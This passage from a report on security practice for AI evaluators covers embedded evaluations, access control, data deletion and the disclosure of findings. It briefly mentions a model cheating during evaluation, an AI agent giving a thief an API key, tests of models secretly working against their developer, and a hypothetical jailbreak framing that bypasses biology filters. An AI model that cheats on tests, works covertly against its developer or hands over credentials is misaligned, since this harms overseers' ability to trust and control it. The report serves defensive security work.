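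METR addresses conflicts of interest mainly through its funding and disclosure. It relies on donations, and its policy is to report any conflict it can't remove, though companies do give it access and model credits. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. It pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, but Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

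The point about authority still stands. Bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't send them home, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. An evaluator can find a flaw without the power to compel repairs, as METR did in the March pilot, but under the present arrangements it can't stop a release over the company's objections. Apollo Research, itself an embedded evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

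Embedded work is also hard for others to repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other researchers can rerun a test on a public model, but they have to take an embedded evaluator's word for much of what it saw. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

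### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Five embedded arrangements were under way or agreed by the end of November 2026.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; continuing | The risks of Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
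| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training |

Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also gives them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require some redactions.

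The access OpenAI gives outside assessors varies with the assessment. Apollo's team will get selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, records of behaviour that monitors flagged, and conversations with researchers. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it has agreed on with OpenAI, and can examine samples of the model's behaviour from that run.

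The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are the most fully described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers most of the practical questions:

- *Devices.* OpenAI provides on-site devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models.
- *Vetting.* OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.
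- *Scope.* The team gets a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It also gets selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
- *Money.* Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- *Disputes.* A disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that isn't enough.

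OpenAI also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for all four assessors.

A developer's right to approve an evaluator's staff is reasonable for security but open to abuse. The developer has good grounds for rejecting someone with an undisclosed job offer from a rival. It could also reject the person most likely to embarrass it and call the reason confidential. If evaluators published how many people each developer had rejected, without naming them, outsiders would have some chance of noticing a pattern.

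### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had promised. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and approves of all four choices, but considers the pilots a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, because the accord was less demanding than what Altman asked for. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

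The critics are right about the wording of the promise. But limiting access to what a task requires is also standard security practice, and a Transluce employee studying alignment tests has no obvious need for the source code of OpenAI's products. The more important question is who decides that a file is unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers explain that reason to them. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI simply decides, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If the refusals are few and well explained, the narrow starting point will matter less. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

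Employees who talk to evaluators take risks too. OpenAI dismissed researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, a decision that is disputed. Embedding evaluators makes such disputes more likely, because they work alongside employees every day and rely on them to speak candidly. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule covers publication, but employees also need to know what they may tell evaluators. A developer could give its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss, and promise not to punish anyone for answering questions about them honestly.

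### A common standard and new legal duties

Evaluators have so far negotiated most of these terms one contract at a time. The AI Evaluator Forum, an organisation for outside evaluators, has tried to set a baseline with its AEF-1 standard, which lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the system features they are testing. The forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible.

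A shared standard saves negotiating time and lets readers compare one evaluation with another. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to describe the conditions it worked under. But under the standard, "sufficient" access can mean almost anything. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the European rules specify when testers need a particular kind of access. A developer and an evaluator could both honestly say that a week of ordinary queries met the standard.

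The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code describes what is appropriate as best practice, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes. The January paper matches these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but that is its own interpretation. If regulators adopted it, a developer meeting the middle standard, AL2, would have to show outsiders some of a model's internals.

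Illinois has taken a different approach with a law known as SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Developers must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor may never need a helpful-only model, but will probably want internal policies, incident records and test results. The law will therefore give more outsiders access to the documents in the last row of the access table, some of which describe a developer's defences.

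These duties will take effect while few organisations are qualified to do the work. Developers may turn to the same handful of evaluators, which would then hold several rivals' secrets. If newcomers take on the extra work instead, some will be handling this kind of material for the first time. Either way, a developer can reduce the danger by keeping the material on its own systems, but evaluators will still have to protect their own laptops, notes and staff.

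## Access control, storage and deletion inside an evaluator

An evaluator that keeps material on its own systems has to decide who may open each file, how to keep everyone else out, and when to delete it. METR described its practices in two 2026 posts, one written before its security incidents and one after.

### METR's two scales

The August post by METR sorts company data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. Two of them cover credentials as well as data:

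| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Released transcripts and results | |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, and any hidden chain of thought | Keys to private models, to hidden chains of thought, or to models without their production safeguards |
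| Highly sensitive information | Developers' model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | |

METR keeps the top two categories behind information barriers. These are rules, enforced by technical controls, that let only people assigned to a project see its material. METR tries not to slow down researchers who work with the other categories. It makes sense to give a key the same grade as the data it unlocks, since anyone who steals the key can get the data. The top category holds a good deal of material. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, mentions non-public information from four leading developers about how they use their models internally.

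These categories depend mainly on where material came from, and much less on what a reader could do with it. Read literally, they would rank a working laboratory protocol that a tester jailbroke out of a public model as less sensitive than a harmless chat with an unreleased model. METR calls the list simplified, and this gap may matter little to an organisation that mostly tests how well models work on their own, but it would matter at Larkfield, which tests models on biology. Larkfield could grade each file twice, once for the client secrets it contains and once for the harm a stranger could do with it, and apply the stricter grade.

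In February, METR described six confidentiality levels that cover what staff say as well as what they store. The levels run from "public" to "internally siloed" and apply to subjects such as funding, policy work and relations with developers. The most restricted details are an unreleased model's capabilities, its testing timetable and its developer's name. Only the researchers directly involved may know these, and they refer to the model by its code name. More of METR's staff can see its own methods and test tasks, much of which it eventually publishes.

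The level appears as a prefix on chat channels and documents, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in a live mock interview. They may say that a named company's published safety plan lacks some component, but should avoid saying that no developer is close to a certain capability, because a listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could learn something from that. Staff also use a codename, "playful-panda lab", instead of the company's name, even when both speakers know which company it is. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews them, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

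### What each control stops

The central login system at METR accepts only FIDO2, a standard that replaces the password with a hardware key or a similar device. It works like this:

1. At registration, the device creates a pair of linked numbers for one website. It keeps the private number and gives the website the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends a random challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to, and the device signs the result with the private number.
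4. The website checks the signature with the public number.

A fake OneDrive page like the one in TA419's phishing campaign has a different address, so the device has no key for it and the thief gets nothing usable on the real site. Leaked passwords, which METR's attackers tried in May, don't work either. An intruder can still act through a computer where the employee is already logged in, or trick an administrator into registering a new device.

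Most of METR's services also accept logins only from devices it has approved. Someone who steals a login therefore also needs an approved device, and a contractor can't read transcripts on a home computer. METR manages its computers centrally and lets only listed programs run on them, which would make it harder for an emailed program such as SugarGh0st to run. It also encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised computers can read them, even if someone breaks into the cloud storage.

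To use a model, a researcher logs in to METR's private network and sends requests through a proxy, an intermediary server that checks an access token with every request. In a set-up like this, the developer's key can stay on the proxy, so researchers never have to handle it. The evaluator can also cut off one person without interrupting everyone else. The key that a thief took in March was on a researcher's personal server, where the private network and proxy didn't protect it.

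That thief got the key by asking an AI agent for it, so an evaluator should treat agents as users who may give away whatever they have. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance for organisations that test models' hacking abilities, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Withholding a key from an agent is more reliable than telling the agent to keep it secret, because the agent may reveal it anyway.

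Within METR's testing platform, researchers can open transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. This limits how much a disloyal colleague, or a thief with one stolen account, can read. Code names protect information in places those permissions don't cover, such as calendars, invoices and conversations. They work only if the surrounding details don't reveal what they stand for. If tests of "playful-panda" always stop just before one company's launches, an outsider can work out whose model it is.

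METR's agent software is public, and METR's core team can read the code that analyses results. But for each evaluation, METR makes a secret fork, a separate copy of the code that only the people on that evaluation can open. Code adapted to an unreleased model may contain the model's real name, the address of its test server, or a workaround for one of its faults. The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview reportedly guessed its location from Anthropic's habits, so even an old address could be useful to someone. Before researchers move an improvement from the secret copy into the public one, they need to remove these details from the code and its edit history.

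METR sends logs from most of its systems to one place, where software looks for stolen accounts and unauthorised reading. An intruder who controls a server can delete the logs on it, as Schulte did at the CIA, but would have to break into a second system to delete the copies. The software asks staff to confirm new logins and escalates any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. Twelve hours is a long time for the most dangerous files, because a thief can copy a few pages of laboratory advice in seconds. By comparison, AISI contained its runaway test within about an hour of discovering it. Larkfield could have alerts about its most dangerous folder ring somebody's phone, and leave other alerts until morning.

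### Why fewer readers matter

Suppose each person with access to a file has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of an attacker getting into their account or computer. If these compromises are independent, the chance of at least one among n people over t years is 1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ.

| Readers | Years the file exists | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% |
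| 5 | 5 | 40% |
| 40 | 5 | 98% |

Readers and years have the same effect in this formula. Five people with access for five years carry the same risk as 25 people with access for one. An evaluator that can't do the work with fewer people can therefore get a similar benefit by deleting the file sooner.

The independence assumption is wrong in at least two ways. Colleagues use the same software and receive the same phishing emails, so their compromises will tend to happen together. If each person's risk is still 2%, this makes the chance of at least one compromise lower than the table gives. But the calculation leaves out attacks on the file's storage, which don't depend on the number of readers. If there is a separate 5% chance each year that somebody breaks into the database, the one-year risk with five readers rises from 10% to 14%, and cutting the number of readers can't take it below 5%.

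Some people pose more risk than others. An administrator who can open every folder counts as a reader of all of them, even if he never opens them. An AI agent with permission to search the archive probably counts as a reader of everything in it too.

### Deleting and keeping

Deletion is the only protection that still works if staff become careless. It would have reduced the CIA's loss of hacking tools, and it matters even more for laboratory advice, which stays useful for longer.

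An evaluator that deletes everything can't defend its own results. A critic who disagrees with how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, needs the original runs to recount it. Evaluators also revise old work. METR mentions a new version of its time-horizon estimates based on historical models. If a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can repeat the original test, so any revision has to rely on the old records.

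Old attacks are useful as regression tests, which check whether a weakness that a developer fixed has come back in a later model. One old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a tester who had deleted it couldn't have checked for that. Developers also need examples of harmful exchanges to train the filters that block them.

Records may also contain something that nobody noticed at the time. A rule to delete everything after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's January incident before anyone knew to look for it.

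These purposes don't all require the same files, however:

| Purpose | What the evaluator needs | What it can usually delete |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating a result | Scores, labels and harmless transcripts | Hazardous answers, once graders agree on the scores |
| Regression testing | Attack prompts | The answers they produced |
| Training a filter | Harmful requests and answers | Its own copy, if the developer has one |
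| Searching for missed incidents | Records of what agents did | Written answers to biology questions |

Hazardous answers are the most dangerous part of the file and seem to be the part evaluators least often need again, so it is sensible to delete them first. If five people at Larkfield can read a set of biology answers and Larkfield deletes it after three months, the formula gives a 2.5% chance of a compromise in that time, compared with 40% if Larkfield keeps it for five years.

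The strongest objection to deleting the answers is that nobody can later check whether Larkfield's biologist graded them too generously. A second specialist can grade the answers before deletion, and Larkfield can keep a small random sample. If one grade in ten is wrong, a sample of 50 from a large set has a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of containing at least one error. Keeping 50 dangerous answers is still a risk, but a thief who wants one particular procedure may not find it among them.

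Larkfield should also set the deletion date before the test begins. If it deleted its transcripts the week after a developer challenged an unfavourable result, outsiders could reasonably suspect it had something to hide.

### Ways to keep part of the record

An encrypted archive protects files that staff rarely need. If Larkfield keeps the decryption key off its network, someone who copies the archive can't read it, and access narrows from everyone on the project to whoever holds the key. Encryption also makes deletion easier, because destroying every copy of the key makes every copy of the archive unreadable, including forgotten backups. Copies made before the files were encrypted remain readable, however, and if Larkfield loses the key by accident, it permanently loses access to the archive.

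Larkfield can require two people to open the archive by splitting the key between them. Suppose the key is 73. The computer picks a random number, say 48, adds it to the key, and keeps the last two digits of the total, which gives 21. One person receives 48 and the other 21. Subtracting 48 from 21, and adding 100 because the answer is negative, gives back 73. Either number alone fits every possible key from 00 to 99 equally well, so neither person can learn anything about the key from their own number. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same.

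If two people each hold half of the archive's key, and each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that a thief gets both halves is 0.02², or 0.04%. It would be about 4% if each of them held the whole key. But the archive stays shut if either person is ill or has left. If three people hold shares and any two can open the archive, the risk rises only to about 0.12%. Splitting the key protects the archive only while it is closed. Once two people have opened it to read a file, the file is only as safe as the computer displaying it.

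Returning material to the developer works well when the developer already has a copy in its logs, because the evaluator can then delete its own and reduce the number of copies. Embedded evaluators leave the material with the developer from the start. Anthropic wants evaluators with deep access to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, while dangerous or commercially sensitive details stay private. Either arrangement makes the evaluator less independent, because it needs the developer's permission to re-examine its own evidence. The evaluator can keep a hash of the file, which would reveal any later alteration but wouldn't oblige the developer to return the file. If the developer had agreed not to store the exchanges, returning them would give it the evaluator's private questions and methods.

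Keeping the scores without the answers is the easiest compromise. Rows that list a question number, a model's code name, a date and a grade will still show in three years whether models have improved, and they contain no laboratory advice. The scores may still be confidential to a client. METR puts results from private models in the same category as the outputs.

### Deletion duties in contracts and in bank tests

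A client's contract may settle some of these questions. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, updated in June 2025, apply to companies that provide it with goods, services or software. Its *Professional services security measures*, from June 2026, cover professional services provided to OpenAI or on its behalf. Either set would bind an evaluator only if the evaluator's contract included it, and a nonprofit that takes no payment may have negotiated different terms.

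Conventional penetration testers, who break into a company's computers with its permission, have worked under deletion rules for longer. The EU requires its most important banks and other financial firms to let testers attack their live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the rules for these tests, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) advises firms on hiring the testers.

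| | OpenAI, suppliers | OpenAI, professional services | EU tests of financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the material goes | At the end of the contract, by deletion or return as OpenAI chooses | After seven years, unless the contract or a data handling plan sets another period | After the test |
| Who may have access | People with formal approval, audited at least quarterly | People on an approved staffing list, reviewed at least quarterly | People who need to know; ECB guidance adds logging |
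| Notice of a security incident | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours | Immediately, under the ECB's model contract terms |
| Evidence of destruction | Certified destruction of physical media | Records of disposal, which OpenAI may ask to see | Formal procedures, under the ECB's model contract terms |

The seven-year default is surprising in a security document, though it may suit contracts and invoices, which companies often have to keep for years. For hazardous answers with five readers, the formula above gives a 51% risk over seven years. An evaluator that signs these terms should use the exception and agree on a much shorter period for this material.

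The 2025 terms have a different weakness, which is that they let suppliers delete backups on their own schedule, so a file may survive in a backup long after its deletion from the main system. An evaluator can't promise deletion unless it knows where every copy is, and a data handling plan helps with this. OpenAI requires one from contractors that store its customers' data, and the plan must state where the data is stored, how it travels, how long it is kept and how it is deleted. Larkfield could write a one-page plan like this before every evaluation, whether or not a client asks.

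The EU rules require testers to securely delete any passwords and secret keys they captured, tell the bank which accounts they got into, and dispose of other test data securely. Staff outside a small control team normally don't know that a test is under way, and everyone involved uses a code name where possible. The ECB strongly recommends hiring a different firm for each test. If the firms deleted nothing, a bank that followed this advice through four tests would leave descriptions of its weaknesses with four firms.

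Complete deletion suits bank testing because the bank keeps the report and has strong reasons to fix what the testers found. A captured password is also useless once the bank changes it. An AI evaluator's findings matter to the public as well as to the developer, and the developer may prefer that people forget an embarrassing one. The banking rule on captured secrets would work well for passwords that a model takes from a real company during a test. But if evaluators also deleted their scores and methods, the developer would have the only record of its own failures.

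Two other provisions in the 2026 OpenAI terms would be difficult for an evaluator. Staff may not provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. This protects secrets, but Larkfield has only one biologist to serve its two clients. The terms also forbid contractors to tell third parties about a security incident involving OpenAI's data or systems, unless OpenAI directs it or the law requires it. Suppose a burglar copied a disk holding material from both of Larkfield's clients. Larkfield could presumably tell the other client about that client's own losses, but might need permission to explain how the burglar got in. Larkfield would do well to negotiate in advance an exception that lets it warn other potential victims.

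### What a SOC 2 report shows

Developers can't inspect every evaluator, so they often ask for an independent audit. A common one is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm compares an organisation's controls with a standard set of criteria. The audit always covers security, and the organisation may add other categories, such as confidentiality. A Type I audit, such as METR's, covers only the design of the controls. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. OpenAI gives Type II as an example of the yearly audit it expects from suppliers.

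Even a Type I report shows that an evaluator has written down its rules, assigned people to them, and let an outsider examine them. It would catch a small evaluator with no process for removing departed employees' accounts. A Type II report might also catch one that has a process but doesn't follow it.

Neither type measures how dangerous the files are or whether a spy could steal them. The organisation writes the description of the systems that the auditor will examine, and that description leaves out private machines. Auditors also check only a sample of records. If 4% of a year's access approvals were wrong and the auditor checks 25 of them, there is a 36% chance (0.96²⁵) that the auditor sees none of the wrong ones. A client will learn more by asking which systems the audit covered and what exceptions the auditor noted than by asking whether a certificate exists.

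### Small teams and personal machines

Large companies' security terms are suited to suppliers that are also large. OpenAI's 2025 terms call for round-the-clock video surveillance wherever a supplier may store its data, continuous network monitoring, and yearly tests of continuity plans. A cloud provider can supply some of this for Larkfield, which can also buy hardware login keys for all its staff for perhaps $1,000. But a Larkfield employee who also runs evaluations still has to review access every quarter and answer the alerts.

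Tightening security can also stop testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident in July. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work, after several teams finished the first phase of improvements with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The pause lasted about two months even though AISI has government backing. A small evaluator in the same position might miss a model's release.

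The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) studied this trade-off in a report that Google supported. According to Smart Thinking's list of the recommendations, RUSI advises giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time. It also advises against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluations. Time limits and smaller files are a good start for a small team because they leave less material to guard.

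Strict rules can backfire if people find ways around them. A researcher who has to wait three days for permission to install a program may run it on a personal server instead, where the evaluator has no logs and no control. Suppose Larkfield's ten staff each have a 2% yearly risk of compromise on company machines, which gives an 18% chance that at least one is compromised. New rules halve each person's risk on those machines to 1%, but lead two people to use their own machines instead, where the risk is 10%. The chance of at least one compromise rises to 25%. These figures are invented too.

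METR hasn't said why its researcher kept the stolen key on a personal server, so the case doesn't prove that strict rules were to blame. METR deliberately applies lighter rules to staff without sensitive access, such as this researcher. It tightened its rules on outside machines in response to the theft. OpenAI's 2026 terms go further by banning personal storage and requiring OpenAI's written approval before anyone uses a device that their employer doesn't manage.

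Researchers are more likely to follow a ban if the permitted alternative is nearly as convenient. Larkfield could let them start a temporary server in the company's cloud account within minutes, using a key that has a low spending limit and expires at the end of the week. They could install whatever they liked on the server, as long as it had no connection to the store of dangerous answers.

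## What to write down, share and publish

Some of an evaluator's most useful security decisions come before it saves anything, because it doesn't have to guard an answer it never saved. Others come at the end of an evaluation, when it has learned something that other people need to know, but each person it tells could lose or misuse the information.

The usual term for this problem, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a jailbroken answer with errors that would ruin a novice's experiment is not an information hazard in this sense, though it may take an expert to spot the errors.

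### Details, ideas and proof that something works

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The text of a jailbreak and a working laboratory protocol are both data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, when a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone. A red team creates a milder idea hazard when it describes in a sentence how its attack works.

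Even the news that somebody has succeeded can help attackers, because it shows that the attempt is worth making. Suppose an attacker believes there is a one-in-five chance that a universal jailbreak exists for some model, and that a search costing $14,000 would find it if it does. The search pays only if the jailbreak is worth more than $70,000 to him. Once an evaluator announces that it has found one, that threshold falls to $14,000. The announcement makes almost no difference if everybody already assumes the model can be broken.

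Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which somebody points out the most potent of many facts that are already public. These are easy to overlook in an evaluation report. For example, a chart of a model's biology scores by topic contains no laboratory advice, but it may show a reader where the model would help most. Bostrom also warns against clumsy suppression, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. A public report written from scratch is often safer than a redacted copy of the internal one, because redactions show where to look.

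### Danger to the public and loss to the company

The paper also classifies information hazards by the kind of harm. An "enemy hazard" strengthens someone who threatens us. An "intellectual property hazard" lets a rival firm obtain a company's know-how and weaken its competitive position. Bostrom therefore counts commercial loss as an information hazard too, so a company that uses the term to protect its trade secrets is not misusing it.

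Anthropic said in October 2026 that it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators, though, need to handle these two kinds of information differently. Accurate advice about a pathogen may still be dangerous in ten years, and almost any additional reader adds some risk. A developer's computing budget is of interest to a few competitors, goes out of date, and does little harm if shared with a regulator who keeps it confidential.

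Readers of a published report can't tell whether the developer deleted a passage to prevent misuse or to protect commercial information. Developers could label each deletion "misuse", "commercial" or both. A description of how a safety filter works would probably need both labels, since it would help a rival copy the filter and an attacker get past it.

### One finding, from first suspicion to publication

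In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, urged biologists to consider misuse at every stage from planning to publication. If a result was risky, they could change the paper's contents, delay its publication or limit who received it, and AI evaluators can do the same.

Suppose Larkfield is testing an unreleased model for a client called Alder. Larkfield's biologist notices that an odd way of framing a request makes the model answer a harmless question that its filters normally block. She suspects the framing would also make the model give dangerous advice, and would work on other companies' models, including the public product of Larkfield's other client, Birch. Nobody has produced anything dangerous yet.

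Larkfield first has to decide whether to run the test. A test is worth the risk if the result could change what somebody does. Alder has said it will delay its launch if the framing gets its model to give sound advice, so the biologist asks the model 40 dangerous questions. The other companies mainly need to know whether their filters fail, and she can check that with questions that the filters normally block but any textbook answers. This safer test can mislead, because a filter may be stricter on the most dangerous subjects, but a failure gives a company enough reason to investigate. The framing works on Alder's model and on three of the four public products she tries, including Birch's.

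She also has to decide how much of each answer to record. The opening lines are enough to show whether the model refuses, so Larkfield's software stops most answers after 50 words and saves only whether the model refused. She needs complete answers to check whether the advice is sound, so she picks eight questions at random and judges all eight answers correct. If only half of the model's answers were sound, the chance of getting eight sound ones would be 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Eight answers are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are enough to justify a delay. Stopping the other answers early leaves Larkfield with 32 fewer dangerous documents to protect.

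People inside Larkfield need different information. The engineer who will retest Alder's fix needs the prompt but not the biology. A second biologist checks the eight answers without seeing the prompt. The director needs to know only that the method exists, which models it affects and who has been told. Keeping this information in three separate documents protects the public, and it also protects staff from what Bostrom calls the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which somebody becomes a target because of what they know.

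This is what Larkfield plans to tell people outside:

| Recipient | Prompt | Dangerous answers | Models named | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | All eight, with grades | Alder's | The same day |
| Birch and the other two affected companies | Yes | None | Each company's own | As soon as Larkfield's contract allows |
| A government testing institute | Yes | Only if it needs them to check the grades | All four | The same week |
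| The public | No | None | Those with a fix | After the fixes, or at a fixed deadline |

Alder gets everything because its engineers have to reproduce the failure and confirm that they have fixed it. Larkfield tells Alder that the method also works on other models but doesn't say whose. Naming the other developers would reveal a rival's weakness to Alder, and that rival trusts Larkfield too.

Larkfield's contract with Alder may prevent it from warning Birch about the flaw in Birch's product. If Alder's confidentiality terms resemble OpenAI's, the framing may legally be Alder's secret, and Larkfield would need Alder's permission to share it with Birch. Larkfield should have negotiated an exception before testing began, since Alder has little commercial reason to grant one afterwards.

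### Passing a warning to other developers

Alder could pass on the warning itself. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such an agreement gives staff a recognised channel and some legal cover for telling a competitor about a jailbreak.

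But it covers only the companies that join. An outside evaluator like Larkfield depends on a member to forward the finding, and the public can't see how often members do so or how much detail they include. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that sharing details with competitors is very hard both socially and legally, and that past attempts at a private programme between companies proved very difficult. Companies therefore learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. This applies more to research on training and monitoring than to jailbreaks, because a company can send a jailbreak in one message and a competitor can test it within an hour.

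Reporting a finding to a government helps if no company responds, or if the finding concerns something the companies don't control, such as which laboratory supplies should be monitored more closely. It also creates another copy of the finding, held by an institution that may have to answer freedom-of-information requests.

An episode in biology shows why the channel has to exist before anyone needs it. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the American biosecurity board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Some researchers and health officials would still have had a legitimate need for those details, but no system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the material. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 judged that nobody could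 set one up in time. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Journals published both that year.

The board reversed its position partly because it had heard new evidence about the risks and benefits. The lack of a channel also contributed, because the only options were then to publish everything or leave health officials without details they might need. Larkfield can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a named contact at each major developer and at one government institute.

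### What the public should hear

Larkfield could state publicly that in October one method got past the biology filters of four of the five models tested, and that three of the developers have since fixed the weakness. The statement would leave out the framing, the organisms and the scores by topic. It would surprise few attackers, who already know that such methods exist, but customers, journalists and lawmakers would learn that the same weakness affected most of the industry.

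The fourth developer is a harder case. Naming it would point attackers to a model that is still vulnerable, but staying silent would remove the pressure on the developer to fix it. Software researchers use disclosure deadlines for this problem. Larkfield could do the same, naming the company after 60 days but still withholding the prompt. If the model is downloadable, a warning mainly helps businesses that have built products on it, since they can add their own filter.

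### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding a finding like Larkfield's has four premises:

1. Attackers read what evaluators publish.
2. What they read saves them work.
3. Defenders can get the same information privately.
4. Nobody can take back a publication.

The first is plausible, since even UK AISI's testers have broken a model with a public jailbreak. The second depends on how well the target model is defended. A published prompt saves an attacker very little on a weakly defended model but might save thousands of dollars on one of the best-defended models.

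The third premise is the weakest. Private reports reach only the defenders whom the evaluator knows about and who respond. They don't reach small companies that run open-weight models in their products, or university researchers who might have thought of a better filter.

On the fourth point, withholding information can also have permanent effects, because a developer may release the model or a parliament may vote on a law while the evaluator waits. Even so, an evaluator can publish a withheld prompt later, whereas publication can't be undone. This is a good reason to delay when in doubt, but only if somebody sets a date to reconsider.

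### The argument for openness

People often sum up the case for openness by saying that defenders can't fix what they never see. Taken alone, that supports telling the developers and doesn't require telling anyone else. Cotra's argument goes further. It concerns the risk of humans losing control of AI, for which there are no settled methods of measurement, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The safety claims companies now make are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.
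2. Outside investigators should therefore act like scientists, producing new evidence and testing hypotheses.
3. Other scientists can judge such work only if they can see the evidence behind it.
4. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate about standards. And readers could tell which evaluators are competent, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

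Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They say the public should rely on independent auditors who see everything and publish their conclusions. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence those conclusions. Financial auditing works in much the same way, but accountants have had a long time to agree on what sound accounts look like. If Cotra is right that nobody yet knows how to measure loss-of-control risk, an auditor of AI companies has to rely more on personal judgement.

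Cotra accepts limits on openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine".

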